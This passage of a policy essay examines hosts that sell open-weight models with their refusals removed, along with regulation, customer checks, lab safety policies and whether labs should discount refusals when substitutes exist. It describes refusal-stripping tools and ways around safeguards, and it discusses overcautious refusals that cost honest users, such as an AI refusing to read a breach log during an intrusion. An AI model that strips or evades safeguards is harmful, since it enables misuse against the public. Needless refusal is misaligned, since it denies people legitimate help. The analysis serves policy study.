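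GitHub permits tools that remove refusals. The law firm Akerman quotes GitHub's position that such code has "educational value" and is a net benefit to security researchers. Weidmann is working to keep Heretic available if sites like Hugging Face take down the models, according to Michigan Public.

A crackdown on repositories would mostly affect people who run small models at home. Three accounts make about half of all the repackaged copies, so removing them would cause real inconvenience for a while. However, copies survived when one prolific distributor's account disappeared. A crackdown would have little effect on a commercial host, which can download the developer's original model, edit out the refusals itself and keep the result on its own servers.

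### Banks, clouds and app stores

Payment firms have already forced one AI company to change its rules. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people, many of which users had used to make pornography without the subjects' consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that pressure from payment processors led to the ban. Civitai's users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models before they disappeared and uploaded them to Hugging Face, so the models stayed public. Nobody seems to have measured whether fewer people used them afterwards.

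The same pressure would probably hurt a subscription business more than a sharing site, because users can re-upload files elsewhere but can't replace the hardware that a hosted service runs on. Venice could fall back on cryptocurrency, which its founder knows well. Committed customers would accept that, but someone who wants a single answer might not bother to set up a wallet.

There seems to be no public case of a cloud company cutting off a host for selling uncensored text models. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report those training powerful AI models. That rule wouldn't have affected Abliteration, which is American and edits models that others have trained. Export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to tighten, are also poorly suited to restraining hosts. They can slow the training of the next Chinese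 model, but a host needs only about eight data-centre chips to serve GLM-5.3, and it can rent them in many countries.

The social network Parler offers a precedent for what might happen if cloud companies cut off the sellers. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, which was popular with Donald Trump's supporters, and Apple and Google removed its app from their stores. Parler was back online about five weeks later with a smaller hosting company. An uncensored model could return faster because it has no community to rebuild. Customers of the router that specialises in stripped models might not notice if a cloud company cut off one of its hosts.

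App stores have power over companion apps, whose customers mostly use phones, but little over services that people reach through a browser or an API. In January 2026, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores because Grok was being used to undress people in pictures. X limited the feature that month, but so many people were protesting by then that it's hard to know how much the threat of removal contributed.

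### Model licences

A developer can forbid harmful uses in a model's licence, but operators of companion sites often breach such terms. Hosting weakens licences further. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* points out that a host's customers receive only the model's answers, not the model itself, so the licence may not bind them. The host is still bound, but a Chinese developer has little reason to sue a small Californian startup to enforce the licence. Some developers don't restrict use at all. DeepSeek, for example, published its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell it.

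### The law in December 2026

American federal law barely addresses the sellers. In August the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework under which the largest US developers can submit new models for a safety check before release. Gizmodo reports that the framework exempts all open-source models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation".

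Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues against exempting these models from the review. Testers can remove a model's refusals first and measure what it does without them, since that is the version a host's customers will get. This answers the usual objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because criminals will use a copy without them. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to run such tests and publish the results before releasing weights. SiliconANGLE reported that in July many technology companies signed a letter opposing additional restrictions on open-weight models.

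Some US officials were reportedly considering a much blunter measure that month, a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed it in a statement for Anthropic, partly because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". That overlooks hosts such as Abliteration, a legitimate US business that runs Chinese models and whose customers may be anyone. The ban would have taken Abliteration's main product off the market, but also stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate its own break-in. Amodei prefers mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and concedes that testing would have to include China to be effective.

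State laws focus on large developers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's SB 53 uses the same threshold for its main duties. Venice's reported revenue of $70 million is about a seventh of the threshold, and Abliteration's is presumably much smaller.

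Congress is considering three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If that requirement covered open weights, the government could act before publication, after which it can no longer keep a model out of circulation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It might not help much here, because an uncensored model that writes malware on request is doing what its seller intended. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Whether any of the three could apply to a Chinese model with its refusals removed, hosted on an American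 server, would depend on the final wording.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on people who modify general-purpose models, such as documenting what they changed. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, a modifier normally counts as a new provider only after using more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the original took 10²⁵ operations, that threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so running all of GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters over ten million tokens of test prompts would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/200,000 of the threshold. A rule based on computing therefore misses the removal of refusals, which changes a model's behaviour drastically but takes very little computing.

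The EU's ban on "nudification" apps depends on what a product does, so small companies aren't exempt. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026) explains that the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied only since 2 December, too recently to have shown results, and it doesn't cover most uses of uncensored text models.

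### Checking the customers of stripped models

Tech Against Terrorism has proposed that inference providers carry out proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. Banks already do something similar when they verify new customers and ask about unusually large transfers. A host might ask customers above a certain volume of use for identification and a business purpose, then look into accounts whose activity doesn't match the stated purpose.

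Whom this would catch depends on the threshold for "at scale". AISI allowed its test agents up to 100 million tokens for a single long simulated attack, so a threshold of ten million tokens a month would catch many automated hacking campaigns, as well as resellers who pass the model on to criminals. It would miss someone who asks twenty questions about explosives, which takes only a few thousand tokens. Checking every customer would cover that person too, but would intrude much more on everyone else's privacy.

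Privacy is a serious objection even if the host stores no prompts. If an uncensored model's customer list leaked, it would embarrass many of the people named, especially those who use the model for role-play. Business customers would lose less privacy, since Abliteration's corporate clients presumably give it their names already.

Security professionals might worry about losing access. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* argues that safeguards imposed by vendors "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else", and points to Hugging Face's defenders, who had weaker tools than their attacker. This objection applies less to identity checks than to refusals, because a tester who passes gets the full model. As with the labs' trusted-access programmes, the people most likely to lose out are freelancers and students who can't easily prove what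 they do. In claiming that nobody else is inconvenienced, Mishcon de Reya also assumes that every offender is determined, when many are not.

Hosts could move to a country without checks, or customers could switch to a host already based in one, much as many Pornhub visitors went to other sites when American states required age checks. But leaving has drawbacks for a company. Abliteration seeks business from defence and government contractors, who would have trouble buying from an anonymous offshore supplier, and Venice is accountable to its investors. The checks would probably bind the best-known sellers but not a fringe of offshore ones, which would have less money and offer less reliable service.

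Customers could also install a model at home, but most could run only a small one, so restraining sellers still has a limited but useful effect. Someone who switches from a hosted GLM-5.3 to a 24-billion-parameter model on a gaming card avoids the identity check but gets much worse help with anything difficult.

### How much the switching rate would fall

Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier lab refuses 100 people who want help with violence, and 30 of them try elsewhere. Fifteen go to an uncensored host that gives 90% as much harmful help as the lab's model would have, ten go to another mainstream chatbot that gives 50% as much, and five use a model run at home that gives 40% as much. If answering all 100 would have enabled 100 units of harm, the substitutes together enable 13.5 + 5 + 2 = 20.5 units.

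Now suppose the uncensored hosts start checking identities. Nine of their 15 customers refuse the check, of whom six give up and three install a home model. The switching rate falls only from 30% to 24%, but the harm falls by a third, to 5.4 + 5 + 3.2 = 13.6 units, because some of the people who still switch now get worse help. The switching rate alone would therefore understate the effect of the checks.

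Most of the nine would be impulsive users and casual offenders. A professional criminal could use a stolen identity, and an organised group could rent its own chips, perhaps through a front company. Restraining the sellers might delay these people by days or add some expense.

Identity checks for customers of stripped models would do even less about hacking. Ordinary hosts sell unmodified GLM-5.3, which refuses hardly any hacking requests, so an attacker who failed a check for the stripped version could rent the original. To lower the switching rate for hacking, governments would have to extend the checks to everyone who rents a strong open-weight model, including thousands of companies that use one to write ordinary software.

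## Whether a lab should discount its refusals because others comply

Governments are unlikely to stop other companies from answering hacking requests any time soon, since even ordinary hosts sell access to open models that answer them. A frontier lab therefore has to set its policy knowing that many of the people it refuses can get help elsewhere. It could give its refusals less weight for that reason and answer more requests, which would also mean refusing fewer honest users. Whether it should do so depends on what it compares its own contribution with, and on whether preventing harm is the only reason to refuse.

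### Marginal risk and its baseline

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed assessing it in six steps, originally to judge the danger of publishing a model's weights. One of their own examples is fake sexual images of real people:

1. Name the threat and who is behind it. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups who make pictures of people they know or of public figures.
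2. Describe the risk that existed without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images.
3. List the existing defences. One nonprofit, for instance, coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can retrain an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no special skill can then use the result.
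5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Nobody can withdraw the models, but a crackdown on versions tailored to this purpose is feasible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case but little in automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for such searches, and they assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers. An open model has since built working exploits for Firefox, so applying the same six steps today would probably give a different answer.

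Without a baseline, two researchers can agree on every fact and still disagree about the danger. An open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but this is less alarming because the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but on their own they don't show that open models added any risk.

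A closed lab can likewise ask how much it would add by answering a request that open models already answer. The six steps aren't enough to decide whether to answer, because they leave out the benefits of answering.

The result also depends heavily on which baseline the lab picks. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Suppose a beginner has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous project with the tools of 2023, 5% with today's best open model, and 6% with a lab's new model. The new model adds five percentage points over the pre-AI baseline and one over the post-AI baseline.

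OpenAI and Anthropic both use old baselines when they decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, considers how much a model helps novices with known biological and chemical threats compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as its baseline for help with new biological and chemical weapons. But several labs take their competitors into account when they decide how much protection to apply to a model they have classed as dangerous.

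### What the labs' policies allow

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, examined these policies in October 2025 in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to other companies' models, some only by implication. The table gives the policy versions the paper discussed, except for Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy.

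| Developer | Version | How other companies' models count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | It keeps its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do, but stronger ones depend partly on competitors |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower its security levels if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
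| Meta | February 2025 | It treats a risk as critical only if the harm would not happen without this particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It compares a model with existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It compares a model with public research and existing tools |

OpenAI's clause bears most directly on refusals. Before lowering a safeguard, the company has to confirm rigorously that the other model exists and lacks comparable protection, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change, share information to support it, and stay more protective than the other developer. This last condition would work quite well between two closed labs, because neither could drop below the other, but it requires very little when the other model has no refusals, since almost any safeguard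 is then more protective.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have applied the clause to hacking. In the *CyberDualEval* tests, GPT-6 Astra refused every risky request even though GLM-5.3 was already public. The clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework that contains it. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, doesn't mention competitors in its rules for accepting risk.

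Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar clause, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic replaced the clause in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it still listed as current on 2 December, keeps the structure introduced in February. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. The first group includes keeping its classifiers and access controls against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now.

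According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's old policy started from a high level of protection and allowed the company to lower it if competitors were lax. Anthropic now starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. It has not lowered any of its existing protections. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes less kindly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first".

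Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if the company's own share of the total risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve. But the policy's table of dangerous capabilities has no row for hacking. The policy therefore does little to stop Anthropic from relaxing its hacking refusals, even though hacking is where open models come closest to replacing Claude.

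Williams, Dreksler and colleagues think marginal risk is a generally sensible idea, but that comparison with competitors needs much more scrutiny before it becomes standard practice. To justify lowering a protection, a company would have to show that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that its protections are weaker, and that the change would not raise the total risk. None of the frameworks explains how to do this. A closed competitor may keep its safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure is likely to underestimate them.

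Open-weight models make the first two points much easier to establish. Anyone can test GLM-5.3, government institutes test models like it, and a stripped version plainly has no refusals. The third point is harder to establish, because total misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Abliteration's advertising and its OpenAI-compatible service make the first two conditions more likely. The third condition probably fails for complex attacks, because an open model could find a flaw and a frontier model could then turn it into a reliable exploit.

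The comparison with competitors works badly for harms that nobody intends. A chatbot that encourages suicidal users does more damage the more people use it. ChatGPT has far more users than Venice, so if OpenAI relaxed its rules on suicide because Venice's models had none, it would expose many people who had never heard of Venice to that harm.

### The argument for discounting

The argument for giving refusals less weight has four premises:

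1. A lab refuses harmful requests in order to prevent harm.
2. The harm that a refusal prevents is the difference between what happens if the lab refuses and what happens if it answers.
3. When another model would give the same person much the same help, that difference is small.
4. Refusals have a cost, which falls mainly on honest users.

It follows that a lab should refuse less where good substitutes exist, because the cost stays the same while the benefit shrinks.

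How much less a lab should refuse depends on how much honest users lose from its refusals. Suppose that blocking some type of request would prevent 100 units of harm if there were no substitutes, but deprives honest users of 30 units of benefit. If substitutes let half of the harm happen anyway, the block prevents 50 units and is still worth having. At 70% it breaks even, and at 90% it prevents 10 units of harm but honest users still lose 30 units of benefit. If honest people hardly ever send such requests and lose only 1 unit, the block is worth keeping until substitutes let 99% of the harm through. Even someone who accepts all four premises would therefore keep refusing requests that almost nobody sends for a good reason.

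The third premise is a factual claim, and it holds much better for some requests than for others. Anthropic relied on something like it when it asked the industry to judge jailbreaks by what they add to existing tools. The first two premises are assumptions about what a lab is responsible for, and most objections to discounting are objections to them.

### How small steps add up

If ten successive releases each carry 5% more risk than the one before, each may look acceptable next to its predecessor, but the total risk rises by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Smaller steps don't help if there are more of them, since twenty increases of 2.5% raise the total by about 64%. A lab that measured against a fixed starting point and allowed a total rise of 10% would have rejected the second release, which would have brought the rise to 10.25%.

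The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include all six companies in the table, calls this "risk creep". The members can cause it together even if each adds only a little risk. Alaga and Chen give the same warning about post-AI baselines.

A defender of discounting can reply that a closed lab adds no risk if it gives attackers only as much help as an open model already does. The risk rises gradually only when a lab goes a little further and calls the excess negligible. This reply is good in principle, but it requires accurate measurement. A lab that overestimates the help available elsewhere by 5% at each policy review will cause the same gradual rise while believing it has added nothing. Public tests by outsiders offer some protection against this error, and they are easier to run on open models than on closed ones.

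A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Compared with the tools of 2021, almost any chatbot is a great help with scam emails, but a model that runs on a gaming computer can now write them. A lab that still used 2021 as its baseline would keep refusing to write these emails, along with some honest marketing, and would prevent very little fraud. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors ignore the standard.

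The current baseline suits a lab deciding whether a particular refusal still achieves anything, while the fixed one suits reports on total risk and decisions about when the whole industry has to change course. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic's duty to acknowledge high risk partly meets this recommendation, but Williams and Freund doubt that a report would alarm people as much as a pause, since the company can publish it and carry on.

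### When each lab points to the others

Three closed labs whose models can all help with the same crime could each reason that its own refusal would prevent nothing, because the other two would answer. If all three answer for that reason, each is right about the others, but only because they made the same excuse. If all three refused, nobody would get help. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues describe the likely result as a "race to the bottom" in which the least responsible company sets the standard.

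Open and closed developers can also use each other as excuses. Kapoor and colleagues sensibly warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because its safeguards can fail. A developer might then justify publishing its model's weights by saying that people can jailbreak Claude anyway, and Anthropic might in turn justify relaxing Claude's refusals by saying that those weights are public.

The best reply is that a model's weights can't be withdrawn once they are published. GLM-5.3 will go on answering hacking requests whatever Anthropic and OpenAI do, separately or by agreement. The excuse that others comply is therefore much stronger for abilities that open models already have than for those that only another closed lab offers. Anthropic shouldn't relax a refusal because Grok complies, since xAI could tighten Grok's rules next week. It also shouldn't discount a refusal because it expects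 an open model to have the same ability in a few months, since the refusal still limits access until then.

Anthropic makes a different argument against acting alone. It says that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument is about pausing development, whereas a lab that refuses a request for malware loses a few customers and may annoy others but can still train its next model.

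Anthropic has since shown that it will sometimes hold back without a promise from others to do the same. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published that month, argued that the danger from AI depends largely on how developers behave. A company that can withhold a whole model can also refuse some requests.

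### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined two versions of this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One is that a single person's contribution is too small to matter, and the other is that someone else would do the same thing anyway.

Against the first, Glover tells a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. In the first raid, each bandit steals one person's bowl. The bandits then have moral doubts, so the next week each of them takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one. The villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is answerable for his fraction of the harm. The ten small increases in risk are a similar case, and a lab can't excuse its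 own increase by saying it was only 5%.

Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, and he was more willing to accept the second version. If someone else really would do the same thing, and the act has no bad side effects, a consequentialist will struggle to say what is wrong with it. But Glover thought people who use this excuse tend to overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others.

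Bernard Williams had attacked this reasoning two years earlier, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to a more enthusiastic man, so refusing may make things worse. Williams thought it absurd to treat this as settling the matter, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. A lab is in much the same position as George if the users it refuses would turn to an unmonitored model that readily complies.

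In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit extended Glover's bandits example with a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether the man died, but Parfit argued that each acted wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm. A lab that helps a user because an uncensored host would have done so has, if anything, a weaker excuse than either shooter, because the other shooter actually fired, while a host that nobody used has done nothing. If Claude gives a poisoner instructions, Claude's developer has supplied the help, even if the poisoner could have used Abliteration instead.

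A lab can seldom be sure that it is replaceable. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), discusses the claim that buying one chicken changes nothing. Most purchases may change nothing, but a few lead the shop to order many more chickens, and a buyer can't tell which ones will. Similarly, some of a lab's users would have given up after a refusal, and the lab doesn't know which, so every answer carries some expected harm.

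The obvious reply to Williams is that when a refusal protects no one, the lab avoids taking part but someone else is harmed. When Claude refused to read Hugging Face's log, the company's defenders lost time during a real intrusion. Glover worried similarly about people who put their own innocence ahead of the results.

Whether a lab should discount its refusals depends partly on how much it knows about the request. If a user writes that he wants to poison his wife, the lab should refuse even if he will certainly find the information elsewhere, because answering would make it a knowing helper and refusing hardly affects honest people. If a user asks for a demonstration of a published software flaw, the lab knows only that some of the people who ask are criminals. It is less responsible for what they do, and refusing would hurt the others, so it can reasonably consider how good the substitutes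 are.

### Liability, trust and example

A lab also has reasons to refuse that don't depend on whether the refused user gives up, such as the risk of a lawsuit. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that a company which recognises a danger, guards against it and then drops the protection because a competitor has none will struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm. They compare such companies to five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, when exposure at any two would have made him ill. Each mine can truthfully say that its precautions would not have saved him, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Awkwardly, a company that never added the protection may be in a better legal position than one that added it and then removed it.

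Public trust is another reason for a lab to refuse even when other models comply. If a lab's model helps with a massacre, few people will be reassured to hear that an uncensored model would have helped too. A reputation for safety can also attract customers, partners and staff. But some refusals reduce trust. If Claude keeps refusing to answer a scientist's ordinary questions, the scientist will trust Anthropic less.

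Labs also influence one another. Anthropic published the first policy of its kind in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these policies. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If one lab's conduct can shift the industry, a refusal that fails to stop anyone today may still help keep other developers refusing next year. The reason to refuse is then the effect on other developers rather than on the refused user. This reasoning is easy to abuse, since a lab could defend any pointless refusal by saying it sets an example.

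Someone who favours open-weight models could accept most of this. Liability and reputation are ordinary business reasons for a lab to refuse, and customers who dislike the refusals can go elsewhere. A supporter of open weights could also agree that a lab shouldn't knowingly help with a crime, as long as this responsibility depends on seeing the particular request. A developer that publishes weights never sees what people ask, but a host handles the requests and so has a weaker excuse, even if it chooses not to look at them.

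Supporters of open models would find it harder to accept that a lab should refuse in order to maintain a norm for other developers, because a norm that every model must refuse certain things would count against publishing weights at all. They might accept a narrower norm, such as testing a model with its refusals removed before release, or leaving dangerous material out of its training, as Moonshot tried to do. Otherwise, the availability of open models gives them less reason to object when a lab refuses. Kapoor and colleagues list as a benefit of open models that more people can decide what a model may do. Weidmann complains that a few companies make that decision for everyone, but the complaint is much weaker once people can take a refused question to another model.

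## An estimate of substitution by type of request

To account for substitutes, a lab needs rough estimates for each type of request, since the numbers for a love scene differ greatly from those for a nerve agent. A refusal that holds prevents a share 1 − s × q of the harm that an answer would have enabled, where s is the switching rate and q is the relative harm. Nobody has measured s or q for any type of harmful request, so the values below are judgements based on indirect evidence, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

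The switching rate weights people by the harm they would do, so determined users tend to raise it. *RAW* found weak evidence that such users persist after a refusal, in two samples of GPT-4o conversations from the same chat site. A refusal made people 7.6 percentage points less likely to write again in the general sample, but only 2.9 points less likely in the sample with a larger share of risky prompts.

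### Values for five types of request

For legal sexual or violent fiction, a switching rate of 0.4 to 0.8 seems reasonable. The customers resemble the Pornhub visitors who moved to sites without age checks, although some people are too attached to one model to accept another. Relative harm is 0.9 to 1.0, because even a small uncensored model can write a love scene. Most of this fiction harms nobody, so refusals prevent very little harm even if they prevent half of it.

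For scam text and simple malware, the switching rate is probably between 0.5 and 0.9. A small-time fraudster may give up, but a professional only has to find a substitute once. Relative harm is again 0.9 to 1.0, because old models already write convincing scam emails.

Refusals prevent the least when both values are high and the most when both are low:

lowest share prevented = 1 − 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.10, or 10%

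highest share prevented = 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, or 55%

If answers to the refused requests would have led to $1 million of fraud, the refusals prevent between $100,000 and $550,000 of it. Most of that uncertainty comes from the switching rate, s. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the share prevented by 38 percentage points when q is held at its midpoint of 0.95, while raising q from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers it by 7 points when s is held at 0.7.

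People who want help with advanced exploit development tend to know where to find other models. The estimated switching rate is 0.6 to 0.9 because some may keep trying to get past a frontier lab's safeguards instead. Relative harm is much less certain, at 0.3 to 0.9, because it depends on the task and the substitute. The low end is based on Kimi K3, which failed to finish any browser exploit in July, and the high end is based on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which have done much better since then.

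The tests by Saebo and colleagues suggest a figure of about 0.8 for more routine work. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78% of the safe requests it accepted, while the open models succeeded on 59% to 64% of risky ones. The comparison is loose because Opus 5.5 accepted only requests to analyse code.

For biological and chemical weapons, a switching rate of 0.5 to 0.9 covers both a lone plotter who may give up and an organised group that almost certainly won't. Relative harm could be from 0.3 to 1.0. The gap between open and closed models can be tiny on test questions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model in August 2025, on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But if the latest frontier models have begun to help novices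 succeed in a laboratory and open models haven't, the real gap is large.

A large gap in laboratory help might make a smaller difference to the harm that results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful at laboratory tasks. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A plotter also has to obtain the materials and spread the disease, problems that laboratory skill alone does not solve.

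The last type covers people in crisis who ask about an attack or self-harm in whatever app is at hand. Their switching rate is probably 0.1 to 0.4, because many act on an impulse that passes, although some already have a second chatbot on their phone. Relative harm is 0.5 to 1.0, since the next mainstream chatbot may also refuse or may help readily. This type excludes organised groups such as Boko Haram, whose switching rate is close to 1.

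| Type of request | Switching rate s (judgement) | Relative harm q (judgement) | Harm prevented | Main source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal sexual or violent fiction | 0.4–0.8 | 0.9–1.0 | 20–64% | Switching rate |
| Scam text and simple malware | 0.5–0.9 | 0.9–1.0 | 10–55% | Switching rate |
| Advanced exploit development | 0.6–0.9 | 0.3–0.9 | 19–82% | Relative harm |
| Biological or chemical weapons | 0.5–0.9 | 0.3–1.0 | 10–85% | Relative harm |
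| Attack planning or self-harm in a crisis | 0.1–0.4 | 0.5–1.0 | 60–95% | Switching rate |

The ends of each range are less likely than the middle because both inputs would have to be extreme at once. The two minimums of 10% also depend on the assumption that, even among determined people, a tenth of the harm would come from those who give up. If everyone switched to an equally harmful substitute, refusals would prevent none of the harm.

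The percentages apply only to attempts where the model refuses and the user doesn't get around the refusal. If Claude refused people in crisis at the same 68% rate as in the test on planning public violence, its refusals would prevent 41% to 65% of the total harm instead of 60% to 95%. The adjustment could be small for exploits, because the strictest closed models refused every risky request, though the researchers did not try to jailbreak them.

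The formula also leaves out any harm the refusal itself causes. For someone who already feels that nobody can help, a bare refusal may be much worse than one that includes a helpline and continues the conversation.

### If the lag disappears or governments restrain the sellers

If the best open-weight models catch up completely, relative harm rises to 1.0 in the first four rows of the table. It stays at 0.5 to 1.0 for people in crisis, because the low end of that range reflects the chance that the next chatbot also refuses, which doesn't depend on how capable it is.

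Suppose the lag stays the same, but every company that sells uncensored models either checks its customers effectively or closes, while ordinary hosts keep selling open-weight models as their developers published them. The switching rate might fall to 0.2–0.6 for fiction and 0.4–0.8 for scams. People could still run small models at home, so it would not fall further. The security company ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", and people had downloaded these models more than 22 million times in 30 days.

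The rate for exploits would not change, because GLM-5.3 on an ordinary host already accepts these requests. For biological and chemical weapons, the low value might fall to 0.4 as a few more lone plotters give up, but the high value would stay at 0.9, because a group can rent its own chips. Ordinary open models such as GLM-5.2 also answer many biology questions. People in crisis mostly use mainstream apps, so their rate would change only slightly, to perhaps 0.1–0.35. These new values are also judgements.

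| Type of request | Harm prevented now | No capability lag | Sellers restrained | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal sexual or violent fiction | 20–64% | 20–60% | 40–82% | 40–80% |
| Scam text and simple malware | 10–55% | 10–50% | 20–64% | 20–60% |
| Advanced exploit development | 19–82% | 10–40% | 19–82% | 10–40% |
| Biological or chemical weapons | 10–85% | 10–50% | 10–88% | 10–60% |
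| Attack planning or self-harm in a crisis | 60–95% | 60–95% | 65–95% | 65–95% |

Only the result for people in crisis stays about the same under both changes. A refusal that holds prevents at least 60% of the harm in every column, because most of these people never look for a substitute. Even if every other chatbot gave them the same help, the figure would be 60% to 90%.

The result for scams also changes little across the four cases. In each, refusals may prevent a useful share of the fraud, but they can't be relied on to prevent most of it.

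The value of refusing exploit requests depends heavily on the lag. Without it, refusals prevent at most 40% of the harm, and perhaps less, because skilled criminals would no longer have a reason to keep a stolen Claude account for the hard parts. Restraining sellers of uncensored models doesn't help. If governments extended the checks to everyone who rents a strong open-weight model, the switching rate might fall to 0.4–0.8. Refusals would then prevent 28% to 88% of the harm with today's lag and 20% to 60% without one, but the checks would place a considerable burden on ordinary software companies.

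For biological and chemical weapons, the low end of the estimate is 10% whether or not open models catch up, but the high end falls from 85% to 50% if they do. Anyone who thinks refusals prevent most of the harm from these requests is therefore assuming that frontier models can give dangerous help that open models can't.

### Published estimates

No published estimate seems to include a switching rate. Most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with the tools people already have, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). But a few researchers have estimated how much harm safeguards would prevent if nobody switched.

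Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat safeguards as a cost in time. Their model multiplies the number of attempts per year, the damage from a successful one and the chance of success, which rises with the time a novice puts in. Without safeguards, getting answers to n requests takes n ÷ Q days, where Q is the number of requests the novice makes per day. With safeguards it takes

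n ÷ Q + E(n)

where E(n) is the time spent getting around them. Suppose a novice would need 30 days with an unguarded model and the safeguards cost another 60. After 90 days the novice has the same chance of success as he would otherwise have had after 30, and many people would have quit by then.

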